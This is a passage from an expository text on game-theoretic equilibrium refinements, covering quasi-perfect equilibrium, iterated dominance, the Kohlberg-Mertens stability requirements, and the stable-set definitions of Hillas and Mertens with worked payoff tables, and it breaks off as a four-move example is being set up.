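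This version of the construction works only if, wherever *s* and *t* give the choosing player the same payoff, they also give every other player the same payoff. Otherwise the tree cannot end at those points, because the choice between *s* and *t* still affects someone's payoff. Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels call the general property, that whenever a player is indifferent between two strategies all the other players are too, *transference of decision-maker indifference*.

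With three or more players there are also two versions of admissibility. One requires that a strategy not be weakly dominated, and the other requires that it be optimal against small independent trembles by the other players. Suppose Player I expects II and III each to make their usual choice. Strategy T gives I a payoff of 1 unless both of them depart from it, and M gives 1 if neither departs or both do. M is not weakly dominated, since it is better when both depart. But if they depart independently, with small probabilities *b* and *c*, T fails with probability *bc* and M fails with probability *b* + *c* − 2*bc*, which is much larger. M is better than T only if both players are more likely to depart than exactly one of them. A perfect equilibrium of the normal form must satisfy the second version, so it excludes M. With two players the two versions are equivalent.

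### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium does not guarantee admissibility. Van Damme showed this in 1984 with a small game in which Player I either makes a choice or hands it to Player II, and both players get 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| | II would choose wrongly | II would choose rightly |
|---|---|---|
| **I keeps the choice and chooses rightly** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
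| **I keeps the choice and chooses wrongly** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **I hands the choice over** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

For player I, handing the choice to player II is weakly dominated by keeping it and choosing correctly. But there is a sequential equilibrium in which player I hands it over and player II chooses correctly, because both players get 1 and neither could do better at any point in the tree.

This equilibrium is also perfect in Selten's sense. Suppose player I would slip at the later choice with probability α, and player II with probability β. Keeping the choice is then worth 1 − α to player I, and handing it over is worth 1 − β. If α is larger than β, player I should hand it over, however small the two probabilities are. Game theorists had commonly assumed that perfect equilibria avoid dominated strategies. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, quote Mertens's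 complaint that four authors "who should have known better", including Mertens himself, helped spread this mistake.

Van Damme's remedy was to let players worry about the mistakes of others but not about their own future mistakes. Pimienta and Shen state the definition as follows. Take a profile σ that gives every move positive probability, and a small number ε. For a move *c* at one of a player's information sets *h*, let *V*(*c*) be the highest payoff that the player can expect from there on after choosing *c*, if the others play σ and the player makes no further mistakes. The profile is *ε-quasi-perfect* if, for any two moves *c* and *c*′ at the same information set,

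*V*(*c*) < *V*(*c*′) implies σ(*c* | *h*) ≤ ε.

A *quasi-perfect equilibrium* is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. In van Damme's game, keeping the choice has value 1 and handing it over has value 1 − β, so player I keeps it in the limit. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential and is also a perfect equilibrium of the normal form, so it never uses a weakly dominated strategy.

A voting game due to Mertens has no equilibrium that is both perfect and quasi-perfect. Two players vote on which of them should do a task, and both get 1 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly. If they vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for himself, a fair coin decides, and the player who gets the task does not learn whether the vote or the coin assigned it. If each votes for the other, a third person does it without risk of error.

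Voting for yourself and doing the task well weakly dominates everything else. If the other player votes for himself and would do the task badly, you get 1/2 by voting for yourself and 0 by voting for him. In all other cases you get 1 either way.

Now let I and II slip at the task with probabilities α and β. Player I's expected payoffs are:

| | II votes for I | II votes for II |
|---|---|---|
| **I votes for I** | 1 − α | 1 − (α + β)/2 |
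| **I votes for II** | 1 | 1 − β |

If α is at least as large as β, voting for II is at least as good for player I in both columns and strictly better in the left one. Trembles give the left column some probability, so player I votes for II. By the same reasoning, player II votes for I if β is at least as large as α. One of these conditions must hold, so in every perfect equilibrium of the tree at least one player votes for the other. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, player I sets α to zero, which makes voting for himself worth 1 and 1 − β/2 in the two columns, and both players vote for themselves.

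Perfect equilibrium gives the odd result because it requires the players to agree on how likely each of them is to slip. A player who is at least as likely to slip as the other then has a reason to leave the task to the other. Mertens (1995), in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, used such a game to argue that quasi-perfect equilibrium may be the better concept. Govindan and Wilson later used quasi-perfect equilibrium to express backward induction in their axioms.

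Blume and Meier think quasi-perfect equilibrium also gives odd results. Suppose a single player can take 1 now, or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. Waiting and then choosing 1 is quasi-perfect, but a player who sees any chance of a later mistake should take the 1 now. In their *perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*, players consider their own future slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than slips by others. It always exists, and it selects the immediate payoff here and the admissible strategies in van Damme's game. It refines quasi-perfect equilibrium, but no concept that always exists could refine both quasi-perfect and perfect equilibrium, because no equilibrium of the voting game is both.

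### Deleting dominated strategies

If no rational player uses a dominated strategy, and everybody knows this, then deleting the strategy should not affect the solution. But deletion can change which of the remaining strategies are dominated. This game is enough to show that a single equilibrium cannot meet both requirements:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
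| **B** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

T strictly dominates both M and B, so Player I plays T. Player II is then indifferent between L and R. If we delete B, L weakly dominates R, and the only admissible equilibrium is (T, L). If we delete M instead, R weakly dominates L, and the only admissible equilibrium is (T, R). So no single equilibrium is admissible in both reduced games.

The two requirements conflict because admissibility makes both M and B relevant, while deletion treats one of them as irrelevant. Player I will not play either, but player II uses them to break a tie. Once one is deleted, player II breaks the tie in favour of whichever reply is better against the other.

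The two solutions give Player I different payoffs, 3 and 2, but the same conflict arises in games where II's plan has no effect on the outcome. Suppose Player I can take 2, leaving II with 0, or play a game of matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Player I takes the 2, since matching pennies never gives more than 1. Deleting either of I's two pennies strategies makes one of II's replies weakly dominant, and which reply it is depends on the strategy deleted. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, II would choose each reply with probability 1/2. These three plans for II differ, but all lead to the same outcome.

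Both contradictions disappear if a solution may be a set that has to *contain* a solution of each smaller game. In the game with T, M and B, the set of all equilibria meets this condition. Requiring the solutions to be identical after a deletion would still be too much. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, give this example:

| | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

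Here T weakly dominates M and L weakly dominates C, so (T, L) is the only perfect equilibrium. If we delete M, (T, C) also becomes perfect, and if we delete C, (M, L) does. Each deletion removes the reason for avoiding the other dominated strategy. The solution of the original game, (T, L), is still a solution of each smaller game, but no longer the only one.

One might hope to avoid the problem by deleting dominated strategies first and applying a concept such as proper equilibrium to what remains. Kohlberg and Mertens considered this procedure and found it too weak, since one can replace a dominated strategy with a constant-sum game of the same value, and the procedure may then fail to isolate the stable solution. Koriyama and Núñez show that it can also lead to an equilibrium that is not proper in the original game:

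| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 2, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | 1/2, 4 | 1/2, −1 |

Only C is dominated initially. Once C is deleted, M weakly dominates T and B, and Player II prefers L against M, so every order of deletion ends at (M, L). But if Player I almost certainly plays M, Player II loses more by playing R than by playing C. Proper equilibrium therefore requires R to be a much rarer mistake than C, which makes T better than M for Player I, so (M, L) is not proper. When Player II plays L, Player I is indifferent among all three rows but Player II is not, so the game violates transference of decision-maker indifference. Koriyama and Núñez prove that if a game satisfies a slightly extended version of that condition and deletion ends at a single profile, that profile has the same outcome as a proper equilibrium.

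### One game, many trees

Backward induction and invariance also conflict, even without any deletion. In the game for this argument, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so Player I's payoffs are enough:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 |

Player I can end the game with T or go on to play matching pennies for a stake of 2. Suppose that I also has an option Y after turning T down. Y ends the game as T would with probability *a*, where 0 ≤ *a* < 1, and otherwise leads to the same place as M. I's expected payoff from Y is 2 − *a* against L and 3*a* − 2 against R. Y is redundant because it is equivalent to a mixture of T and M, so every value of *a* gives a tree with the same reduced normal form.

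After I has turned T down, the players face a subgame with the rows M, B and Y. Let *q* be the probability that II plays L. In the equilibrium of this subgame, I mixes B and Y, so II must make them equally good:

2 − 4*q* = (2 − *a*)*q* + (3*a* − 2)(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = (4 − 3*a*)/(8 − 4*a*). I's payoff in the subgame is *a*/(2 − *a*), which is less than 1, so I chooses T at the start. Each tree therefore has just one sequential equilibrium. The outcome is always T, but II's plan depends on *a*. When *a* is 0, II plays L with probability 1/2. When *a* is 1/2, the probability is 5/12, and it approaches 1/4 as *a* approaches 1.

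Invariance requires all these trees to have the same solution, but no single equilibrium is sequential in all of them. Proper equilibrium does not solve this problem, because a proper equilibrium is guaranteed to induce a sequential equilibrium only in trees with the same normal form, and each value of *a* adds a different row to the normal form.

If Y is a lottery between T and B instead, the same calculation gives values of *q* from 1/2 up to, but not including, 3/4. T is a best reply for I exactly when *q* is between 1/4 and 3/4. A closed set that contains the backward induction equilibrium of each of these trees must therefore contain the whole component of equilibria in which I plays T.

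### What a set of equilibria means

A set can still be an adequate solution. In the last game, player I needs to know only that *q* lies between 1/4 and 3/4 to choose T, and nothing in the game gives player I a reason to form a more exact opinion. Player II then never has to move, so the set leaves open only what player II would do after a move that player I has no reason to make.

This reading works less well with more players. If a third player's payoff depends on guessing II's plan, and the third player's own choice affects nobody else, that player's best choice varies within the set. The solution then no longer specifies what every player should do. Game theorists have not fully settled how to interpret a set in such cases.

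The sets should not be too large either. The set of all Nash equilibria of a game would satisfy several of the requirements without selecting anything, so Kohlberg and Mertens asked for connected sets. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) points out that connectedness keeps a solution within one component, which is necessary if the theory is to choose between outcomes. With generic payoffs, the solution then has a single outcome, but this can fail when there are ties. Mertens gives a game with perfect information and one subgame perfect equilibrium in which the only stable set, by his own later definition, contains equilibria with different outcomes.

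### The requirements of 1986

With sets allowed, Kohlberg and Mertens could state what they wanted from a solution concept:

- *Existence*: every game has at least one solution.
- *Connectedness*: every solution is a connected set of Nash equilibria.
- *Backward induction*: a solution of a tree contains a backward induction equilibrium of that tree, such as a sequential equilibrium.
- *Invariance*: games with the same reduced normal form have the same solutions.
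- *Admissibility*: no equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy.
- *Iterated dominance*: a solution contains a solution of any game that results from deleting a weakly dominated strategy.

Every equilibrium in the set must be admissible, but only one has to satisfy backward induction. If all of them had to, the family of trees with different values of *a* would rule out every solution.

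Kohlberg and Mertens offered the list as a benchmark for checking definitions and warned readers not to treat it as a system of axioms. Some requirements use terms from outside decision theory. Connectedness, for example, concerns the shape of a set of equilibria and does not correspond to any principle of individual choice.

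## Stable sets: the definitions of Kohlberg, Mertens and Hillas

Kohlberg and Mertens looked for solutions that meet their requirements among the sets of equilibria that survive small changes to the game. A perfect equilibrium need only survive one sequence of such changes, Selten's trembles, but Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution to survive every small change of a given kind. A single equilibrium often cannot do this, but a set can, because different changes may lead to different members of the set. To show that such sets always exist, they first proved a theorem about all games of a given size at once.

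### The graph of equilibria

If the number of players and strategies is fixed, a game is a list of payoffs, and so a point in a space. The *graph* of equilibria is the set of all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria. The *structure theorem* of 1986 shows that this graph is a deformed copy of the space of games. The two are in one-to-one correspondence, continuous in both directions, and one can smooth out the folds in the graph until exactly one point lies over each game. Van Damme compares the graph to a rubber sphere around the sphere of games, with folds but no holes, gaps or knots.

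A one-parameter family of games illustrates this. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, plus an extra *t* for choosing A. If the other player chooses A with probability *p*, then A has expected payoff *p* + *t* and B has expected payoff 1 − *p*. For *t* between −1 and 1 there are three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability (1 − *t*)/2. Only the first remains when *t* is above 1, and only the second when *t* is below −1.

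With *t* on the horizontal axis and the probability of A on the vertical axis, the graph is a single unbroken line with two folds. It runs right along the bottom to *t* = 1, turns back and rises to the top at *t* = −1, then runs right along the top.

To straighten the line, add the difference between the probabilities of A and B to the difference between their payoffs:

*z* = (2*p* − 1) + (2*p* + *t* − 1) = 4*p* + *t* − 2.

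Each value of *z* then corresponds to exactly one game and one equilibrium of that game:

| *z* | Equilibrium | Game |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | both choose B | *t* = *z* + 2 |
| between −1 and 1 | both choose A with probability (1 + *z*)/2 | *t* = −*z* |
| 1 or more | both choose A | *t* = *z* − 2 |

The general proof uses the same method. It adds each strategy's probability to its expected payoff. In an equilibrium, all the strategies that a player uses have the same payoff *v*, and none of the player's other strategies has a higher one. So a strategy's probability is the amount by which its sum exceeds *v*, or zero if it does not, and *v* is the level at which these amounts add up to 1. The sums therefore determine the equilibrium. Given how each strategy's payoff varies with the other players' choices, the sums also determine the one remaining constant in each strategy's payoff. There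 are as many sums as constants, so the graph has the same shape as the space of games.

The theorem implies that some component survives every small change in payoffs. In the example, we can follow the line from left to right and count +1 each time it passes over a given *t* moving right and −1 each time it passes over it moving left. The total is always +1 because the line starts at the far left and ends at the far right. For *t* between −1 and 1, the three equilibria count +1, −1 and +1. The same kind of count works in higher dimensions for almost all games, because equilibria appear and disappear at folds in pairs of opposite sign.

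Each component of a game's equilibria can be enclosed in a boundary that contains no other equilibria. If a change in payoffs is small enough, no equilibrium crosses the boundary. Equilibria inside can appear or vanish only in pairs of opposite sign, so their signed count stays the same. This count is the *index* of the component. If it is not zero, every nearby game has an equilibrium inside the boundary. The indices of all the components add up to +1, so at least one component has a non-zero index. A component with a non-zero index is called *essential*.

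At *t* = 1 in the example, the equilibrium in which both players choose B lies on a fold and has index 0. It disappears when *t* rises to 1.01, while the equilibrium in which both choose A, which has index +1, remains.

### Three kinds of small change

Call a closed set of Nash equilibria *robust* to a class of changes if every sufficiently small change in the class leaves the game with an equilibrium as close to the set as we like. Kohlberg and Mertens defined three concepts in this way, each as a *minimal* robust set, meaning one that contains no smaller closed set that is also robust. The concepts differ in the changes they consider:

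- A *hyperstable set* is robust to all small changes in payoffs, both in the game itself and in every game with the same reduced normal form.
- A *fully stable set* is robust to restrictions of the players' mixed strategies. Each player may use only a convex region with finitely many corners, which almost fills the original set of mixed strategies but keeps away from its edges.
- A *KM-stable set* is robust to trembles. Each player *i* has a small number δᵢ and a mixed strategy τᵢ that gives every pure strategy positive probability. A player who chooses σᵢ actually plays (1 − δᵢ)σᵢ + δᵢτᵢ.

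Each tremble restricts a player to a slightly smaller copy of their strategy set. Each restriction has the same effect as a small payoff change in an equivalent game, because every corner of the restricted set has nearly the same payoffs as some mixed strategy in the original game. So every hyperstable set contains a fully stable set, and every fully stable set contains a KM-stable set. An essential component stays essential when one adds redundant strategies, so every game has a hyperstable set inside a single component, and therefore also has a fully stable set and a KM-stable set.

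Hyperstable and fully stable sets can contain dominated strategies. Van Damme gives an example, a short game in which Player I can stop or go on. If I goes on, Player II can take the money or leave it, and if II leaves it, I chooses between *t* and *l*:

| | Take | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Go on, then *t*** | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| **Go on, then *l*** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

Stopping is strictly dominated, so player I goes on and player II takes the money. Player I is then indifferent between the two plans for going on, *t* and *l*, and every mixture of them gives an equilibrium. Only *t* is admissible, because *l* is worse than *t* if player II leaves the money.

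If we raise I's payoff from the *l* plan by 0.01, the only equilibrium is *l* with Take, so a hyperstable set must contain that equilibrium. We could instead add any mixture of the two plans as a new pure strategy and raise its payoff by 0.01, which makes that mixture the only equilibrium. A hyperstable set must therefore contain the whole component.

For full stability, suppose player I slips and stops 2% of the time when intending *t* but only 1% of the time when intending *l*. Each slip lowers I's payoff by 4 if player II takes, so *l* is better than *t* as long as II leaves the money less than 4% of the time. Every fully stable set therefore contains the dominated plan too.

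Under a KM tremble, player I makes the same mistakes whichever strategy he intends. The comparison between *t* and *l* then depends only on what player II does, and *t* is strictly better because II sometimes leaves by mistake. The same reasoning applies to any dominated strategy, so KM-stable sets contain only admissible equilibria. Kohlberg and Mertens rejected hyperstable and fully stable sets because they fail admissibility, and regarded KM-stable sets as nearly right.

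### Gul's three-player game

Their reservation about KM-stable sets came from an example that they credit to Faruk Gul. Player III can stop, which gives the three players (0, 0, 2), or go on to a game in which all three simultaneously choose *a* or *b*. If III chooses *a*, the payoffs are:

| | II: *a* | II: *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **I: *a*** | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 5 |
| **I: *b*** | 1, 1, 5 | 0, 0, 1 |

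If III chooses *b*, the same payoffs apply with *a* and *b* exchanged. So I and II want to match III, while III most wants I and II to differ from each other.

The simultaneous game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone chooses each letter with probability 1/2. III then expects 2.75 from going on, which is more than 2, so going on is the only subgame perfect outcome and the only sequential equilibrium outcome.

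Consider the two equilibria in which III stops and I and II either both plan to play *a* or both plan to play *b*. Suppose III occasionally goes on by mistake and then chooses *a* with probability α. When this happens, I and II each get 3α if both play *a*, 3(1 − α) if both play *b*, and 1 if they differ. Both playing *a* is an equilibrium between them if α is above 1/3, and both playing *b* is one if α is below 2/3, so at least one of the two is always an equilibrium. Against either pair of plans, III gets at most 1 from going on, so III stops.

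Every small tremble therefore leaves an equilibrium near one of these two points. Neither point is KM-stable alone, because I and II will not play *a* when α is near 0 or *b* when α is near 1, but the two together form a KM-stable set. This set is not connected, and it excludes the only backward induction equilibrium, which has a different outcome. That equilibrium is also a KM-stable set on its own, so the definition admits a bad solution as well as the sensible one.

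### Proposition 6A

KM-stable sets satisfy iterated dominance. By Proposition 6A of the 1986 paper, a KM-stable set of a game contains a KM-stable set of any game obtained by deleting a dominated strategy. The proof relies on players using dominated strategies only by mistake.

If *S* is a KM-stable set and *d* is a weakly dominated strategy, then *S* contains a KM-stable set of the game without *d*. Given any small tremble for the smaller game, we can use the same tremble in the full game but also give *d* a tiny share λ of the mistakes. By stability, the full game with this tremble has an equilibrium near *S*. Since the other players' mistakes give every strategy positive probability, *d* is strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it, so its player uses it only by mistake. As λ goes to zero, the limit of these equilibria gives *d* no probability and is an equilibrium of the smaller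 game with the original tremble. This limit is still near *S*. So *S* is robust to every small tremble in the smaller game and must contain a minimal robust set, which is KM-stable in that game.

In the outside-option game from the first section with *x* = 0, T strictly dominates B. Without B, L weakly dominates R, and without R, M strictly dominates T. Applying the proposition three times shows that every KM-stable set contains (M, L). Each player strictly loses by deviating from (M, L), so the set {(M, L)} is robust to all small trembles. Because KM-stable sets are minimal, it is the only one.

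Perfect and sequential equilibrium allow the equilibria with T, but these equilibria survive only some trembles. For example, if Player I slips to M and B equally often, II plays L, and I then does better with M than with T. Proposition 6B extends the result to strategies that are not best replies to any equilibrium in the set, and stability's forward induction properties follow from it.

### Hillas: perturbing the best replies

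Gul's bad set survives because each tremble is fixed in advance, whatever the players plan to do. One repair is to allow trembles that depend on those plans.

The best-reply rule assigns to each strategy profile the players' best replies to it, and a Nash equilibrium is a profile that is among its own best replies. A KM tremble changes this rule by moving every reply slightly towards τ, by the same fraction everywhere. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas 1990) also allows other changes. In van Damme's statement of the definition, the changed rule must assign to each profile a closed, convex set of replies close to the true best replies, without sudden gaps as the profile varies. A set is stable if it is a minimal closed set of equilibria such that, in every equivalent game, every rule of this kind has a profile near the set that is among its own replies.

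In Gul's game, suppose player III's mistakes go to *b* when players I and II are likely to play *a*, and to *a* when they are likely to play *b*, with a gradual transition in between. This changes III's replies only slightly. But if I and II plan *a*, III's mistakes all go to *b*, so they should switch to *b*, and likewise from *b* to *a*. No equilibrium remains near either of the two points, so only the backward induction outcome is stable in Hillas's sense.

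The enlarged class of changes does not bring back dominated strategies, as the taking game illustrates. If II is certain to take the money, I's best replies include both *t* and *l*. If II leaves it with any positive probability, I's only best reply is *t*. Raising the payoff from *l* by 0.01 makes *l* the best reply even when II leaves the money with probability 0.005. This change in payoffs is small, but the change in best replies is not, because I's reply at that profile jumps from *t* to *l*. Hillas also showed that there is little freedom in choosing which changes to the best replies count as small.

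The 1990 paper claimed that the new concept met every requirement on the 1986 list, but its proofs of iterated dominance and forward induction contained errors. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* gave correct proofs using an equivalent definition, and Hillas, Jansen and colleagues (2003) later gave a direct proof in *Independence of inadmissible strategies and best reply stability*. Hillas and Kohlberg also mention a problem with invariance in the original definition. Van Damme's version, which explicitly covers equivalent games, satisfies invariance.

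Philip Reny suggested, and Hillas independently discovered, a smaller enlargement of the KM trembles. It restores backward induction and keeps admissibility, but splitting one player into two agents who never both move in the same play of the game can change the solutions.

### Mertens: a cover that cannot slide off

Mertens kept the original trembles but changed the condition a solution must meet under them. A small tremble and an equilibrium of the game with that tremble form a pair, which lies over the tremble much as the points of the earlier graph lie over games. KM stability requires the pairs near the solution to cover every small tremble. In Gul's game they do, but in two pieces that overlap in the middle.

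We can picture the trembles as a disc and the nearby equilibria as a rubber sheet lying on it, pinned wherever it touches the rim. A single sheet that covers the whole disc and is pinned all the way round cannot slide onto the rim without tearing. Two smaller sheets can also cover the disc if one is pinned along the left part of the rim, the other is pinned along the right, and they overlap in the middle. But each of these can slide onto its own part of the rim without tearing, which leaves the middle uncovered.

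In Gul's game the disc is the interval of values of α from 0 to 1, and its rim is the two end points. The equilibria in which I and II plan *a* cover the values from 1/3 to 1 and touch only the right end. Those in which they plan *b* cover the values from 0 to 2/3 and touch only the left end, so each piece can shrink to its end point. The backward induction equilibrium continues in one piece from 0 to 1, and no continuous movement that keeps both ends fixed can uncover the middle.

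If a cover cannot slide off, then any continuous rule that assigns a tremble to every pair of a tremble and an equilibrium must assign at least one pair the tremble it already has. Govindan and Wilson explain how this leads to backward induction. Let the rule assign to each equilibrium a tremble in which players make worse mistakes much less often. A pair that already has its assigned tremble is then an ε-proper profile, and as ε goes to zero, such profiles lead to a proper equilibrium in the solution. In Gul's game, suppose the rule sends III's mistakes to *b* when the others plan *a*, and to *a* when they plan *b*. No pair in either of the two pieces has the tremble this rule assigns to it.

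The complete definition is more technical. A set *S* of equilibria is *Mertens-stable* if there is a closed collection *X* of pairs of trembles and equilibria that satisfies three conditions:

1. The equilibria in *X* that belong to the zero tremble are exactly those in *S*.
2. *X* is connected near *S*, and remains so when we consider only trembles that give every strategy positive probability.
3. The projection from *X* to the small trembles is nontrivial in *cohomology*.

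Cohomology is a branch of algebraic topology that detects covers by counting. Roughly, the third condition is that the number of equilibria in *X* is the same and not zero for almost every small tremble, counting each equilibrium as positive or negative according to its orientation, as with the folded line. A non-zero count implies that the cover cannot slide off, but the converse is false when *X* has more dimensions than the space of trembles. Mertens used the stronger condition because the weaker one, that the cover cannot slide off, does not make solutions immune to duplicate strategies.

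The count can use rational numbers or remainders after division by a prime. In the second part of *Stable Equilibria* (1991), Mertens showed that a natural condition on unrelated games, the decomposition axiom, rules out most other ways of counting. Govindan and Wilson use rational numbers. With remainders after division by 2, a set whose count is 2 would fail, and they see no intuitive reason to reject it. For games in tree form with generic payoffs, a set that passes with remainders also passes with rational numbers.

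Mertens also dropped minimality, because it conflicts with the principle that solutions should depend only on the players' rational choices. Mertens-stable sets satisfy everything on the 1986 list and further conditions such as the small worlds property, which concerns irrelevant players. According to Mertens (1989), the new definition gives the same solutions as the old one except in "made up" examples. *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* shows that Hillas's requirement is weaker than Mertens's, and every Mertens-stable set contains a set that is stable in Hillas's sense.

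Mertens's definition is difficult to apply, and Govindan and Wilson call checking its conditions "a forbidding task". Most economists who apply stability use its properties to eliminate all the candidates but one, then rely on the existence theorem. In *Strategic stability of equilibria*, Grigis De Stefano (2014) proposed two refinements that generalise KM stability more directly and have all the properties that Mertens established in 1989.

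### Payoff changes and trembles

Essential components come from the structure theorem, which concerns payoffs, while KM-stable and Mertens-stable sets concern trembles. A tremble amounts to a special kind of payoff change, in which each strategy earns what it would if mixed with a few mistakes, so robustness to payoff changes is more demanding than robustness to trembles. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) notes that a component with a non-zero index contains a Mertens-stable set, and hence a proper equilibrium.

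An equilibrium is *strict* if every player would lose by changing strategy alone, and strict equilibria have index +1. In the outside-option game, (M, L) is strict, so the component in which T is played must have index 0. By the same argument, the component of the entry game in which the entrant stays out has index 0.

A component with index 0 may nevertheless contain Mertens-stable sets. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss an example that van Damme devised for a different purpose:

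| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The equilibrium (U, L) is strict and has index +1, so the component in which player I plays T has index 0. In one subset of this component, player II mixes L and C, playing L with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose player I sometimes departs from T by mistake, and plays U in a fraction α of those cases. Player II is indifferent between L and C when U makes up 2/3 of all departures from T, deliberate or mistaken. If α is below 2/3, player II plays L with probability 2/3, which makes player I indifferent between T and U, and player I deliberately plays U just often enough to bring the share of U up to 2/3. If α is above 2/3, player II plays L with probability 1/3, and player I deliberately plays some D to bring the share down. As α goes from 0 to 1, these equilibria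 form one connected path that covers every value of α, so the subset is Mertens-stable.

A second set, in which II mixes C and R, works in the same way. Other equilibria connect the two sets, so they belong to one component. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that each set might have its own index, +1 for one and −1 for the other, and they find it somewhat unwarranted to reject T because these indices cancel. The game disproves Klaus Ritzberger's conjecture that Mertens-stable sets always lie in essential components.

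The reverse question is whether payoff changes can always remove a component with index 0. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of suitable functions from strategy profiles to strategy profiles, such as the one Nash used. If all small changes to the function are allowed, topology shows that a component with index 0 can be removed. With one variable, a fixed point is a point where the graph of the function meets the diagonal. Its index is +1 if the graph crosses from above to below and −1 if it crosses from below to above. Bending the graph away from the diagonal can remove two neighbouring crossings of opposite sign. But not every small change in the function corresponds to a small change in payoffs.

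Esther Hauk and Sjaak Hurkens found a game in which the difference matters. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) describes it as a choice by Player I between a payoff of zero for both players and a simultaneous game with three strategies each. The component in which I takes the zero has index 0, but every small payoff change leaves an equilibrium near it. This refuted an earlier conjecture by Govindan and Wilson. Hauk and Hurkens proposed instead that index 0 components fail this test in some *equivalent* game. If so, the hyperstable components are exactly the essential ones.

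Govindan and Wilson (2005), in *Essential Equilibria*, proved a version of this for all finite games. Their version uses *uniform* hyperstability, which requires a single bound on the size of payoff changes to work for all equivalent games. Pahl and Pimienta proved the conjecture itself for two-player game trees with generic payoffs, and have since extended the result to any number of players. Govindan and Wilson suspect that the conjecture fails for some non-generic games.

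Pahl and Pimienta's variant of the outside-option game, from the first section, illustrates the proof. If Player I goes in instead of taking the 2, the players simultaneously choose between two ways of coordinating, the first with payoffs (3, 1) and the second with payoffs (1, 3). A mismatch gives both 0. I stays out if II chooses the second way with probability 1/3 or more. Two equilibria of the game after entry meet this condition, the pure one with payoffs (1, 3), which has index +1, and a mixed one, which has index −1. Their indices sum to zero, so after adding redundant strategies one can change the payoffs slightly and remove both equilibria.

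Now suppose that, with a tiny probability, chance puts the players directly into this altered game, and player II cannot tell whether chance or player I brought them there. If player I stays out, player II moves only when chance has chosen the altered game, so player II's behaviour must belong to an equilibrium of that game. None of those equilibria deters entry, so player I goes in. The component with Out has therefore disappeared, even though the payoffs have changed only slightly.

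Essential components, like hyperstable sets, may include dominated strategies. Govindan and Wilson regard admissibility as fundamental and therefore prefer Mertens stability. Wilson had earlier proposed using payoff robustness to choose among components and admissibility to choose equilibria within the chosen component.

The table compares the definitions with the 1986 requirements. "Not always" means that some sets satisfying the definition lack the property, or that nothing in the definition guarantees it.

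| | Existence | Connectedness | Backward induction | Invariance | Admissibility | Iterated dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperstable sets** | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| **Fully stable sets** | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| **KM-stable sets** | Yes | Not always | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hillas's stable sets** (van Damme's version) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
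| **Mertens-stable sets** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Essential components** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |

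## Deriving stability from invariance and strong backward induction

Mertens-stable sets satisfy every requirement on the 1986 list, but so do Hillas's stable sets, so the list does not single out one concept. A derivation has to show that the requirements imply stability. Govindan and Wilson proved a theorem of this kind for all finite games in 2006. Kohlberg and Mertens had a comparable result, but only for a single equilibrium that uses every best reply and withstands all trembles in every equivalent tree, and some games have no such equilibrium.

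The theorem shows that Invariance and a strengthened form of backward induction together imply that every solution is robust to all small trembles. KM-stable sets are the minimal sets with this robustness, so every solution contains a KM-stable set.

### The two assumptions

*Invariance.* As before, if two games have the same reduced normal form, every solution of one must translate into a solution of the other. *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson 2004), an earlier draft, assumes only that if a game is enlarged by adding redundant strategies, each solution of the original game contains the translation of some solution of the larger one. The proof uses only this weaker assumption.

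*Strong Backward Induction.* An *action perturbation* assigns two small positive numbers to each information set, a floor and a ceiling, with the floor no higher than the ceiling. A profile is quasi-perfect for this perturbation if it meets two conditions:

1. Every move has at least the floor probability.
2. A move has more than the ceiling probability only if it begins a continuation that is optimal against the other players' trembling strategies, assuming that the player makes no further mistakes.

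Strong Backward Induction requires that, for every game tree and every sequence of action perturbations that shrinks to zero, each solution contain a limit of profiles that are quasi-perfect for perturbations in that sequence. This is more demanding than ordinary quasi-perfection, which needs only one suitable sequence. Different sequences may lead to different members of the solution.

Mertens-stable sets satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem is not vacuous. The rule that assigns to each game the set of all its Nash equilibria also satisfies them. The assumptions therefore limit which equilibria a solution may leave out, but allow it to be large. In the outside-option game with *x* = 0, every solution must contain (M, L), because {(M, L)} is the only KM-stable set. A solution might also contain the equilibria with T, unless we add a requirement such as connectedness.

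### A game with four moves

Govindan and Wilson use a game in which two players alternate to illustrate how the assumptions work together. Player I can stop, which gives (1, 0), or pass. Player II can then stop, which gives (0, 2), or pass. Player I can then stop, which gives (3, 0), or pass. Finally, Player II can stop, which gives (0, 4), or pass, which gives (0, 0).

Write D for stopping at the first opportunity, *d* for stopping at the second, and *a* for always passing. The table is:

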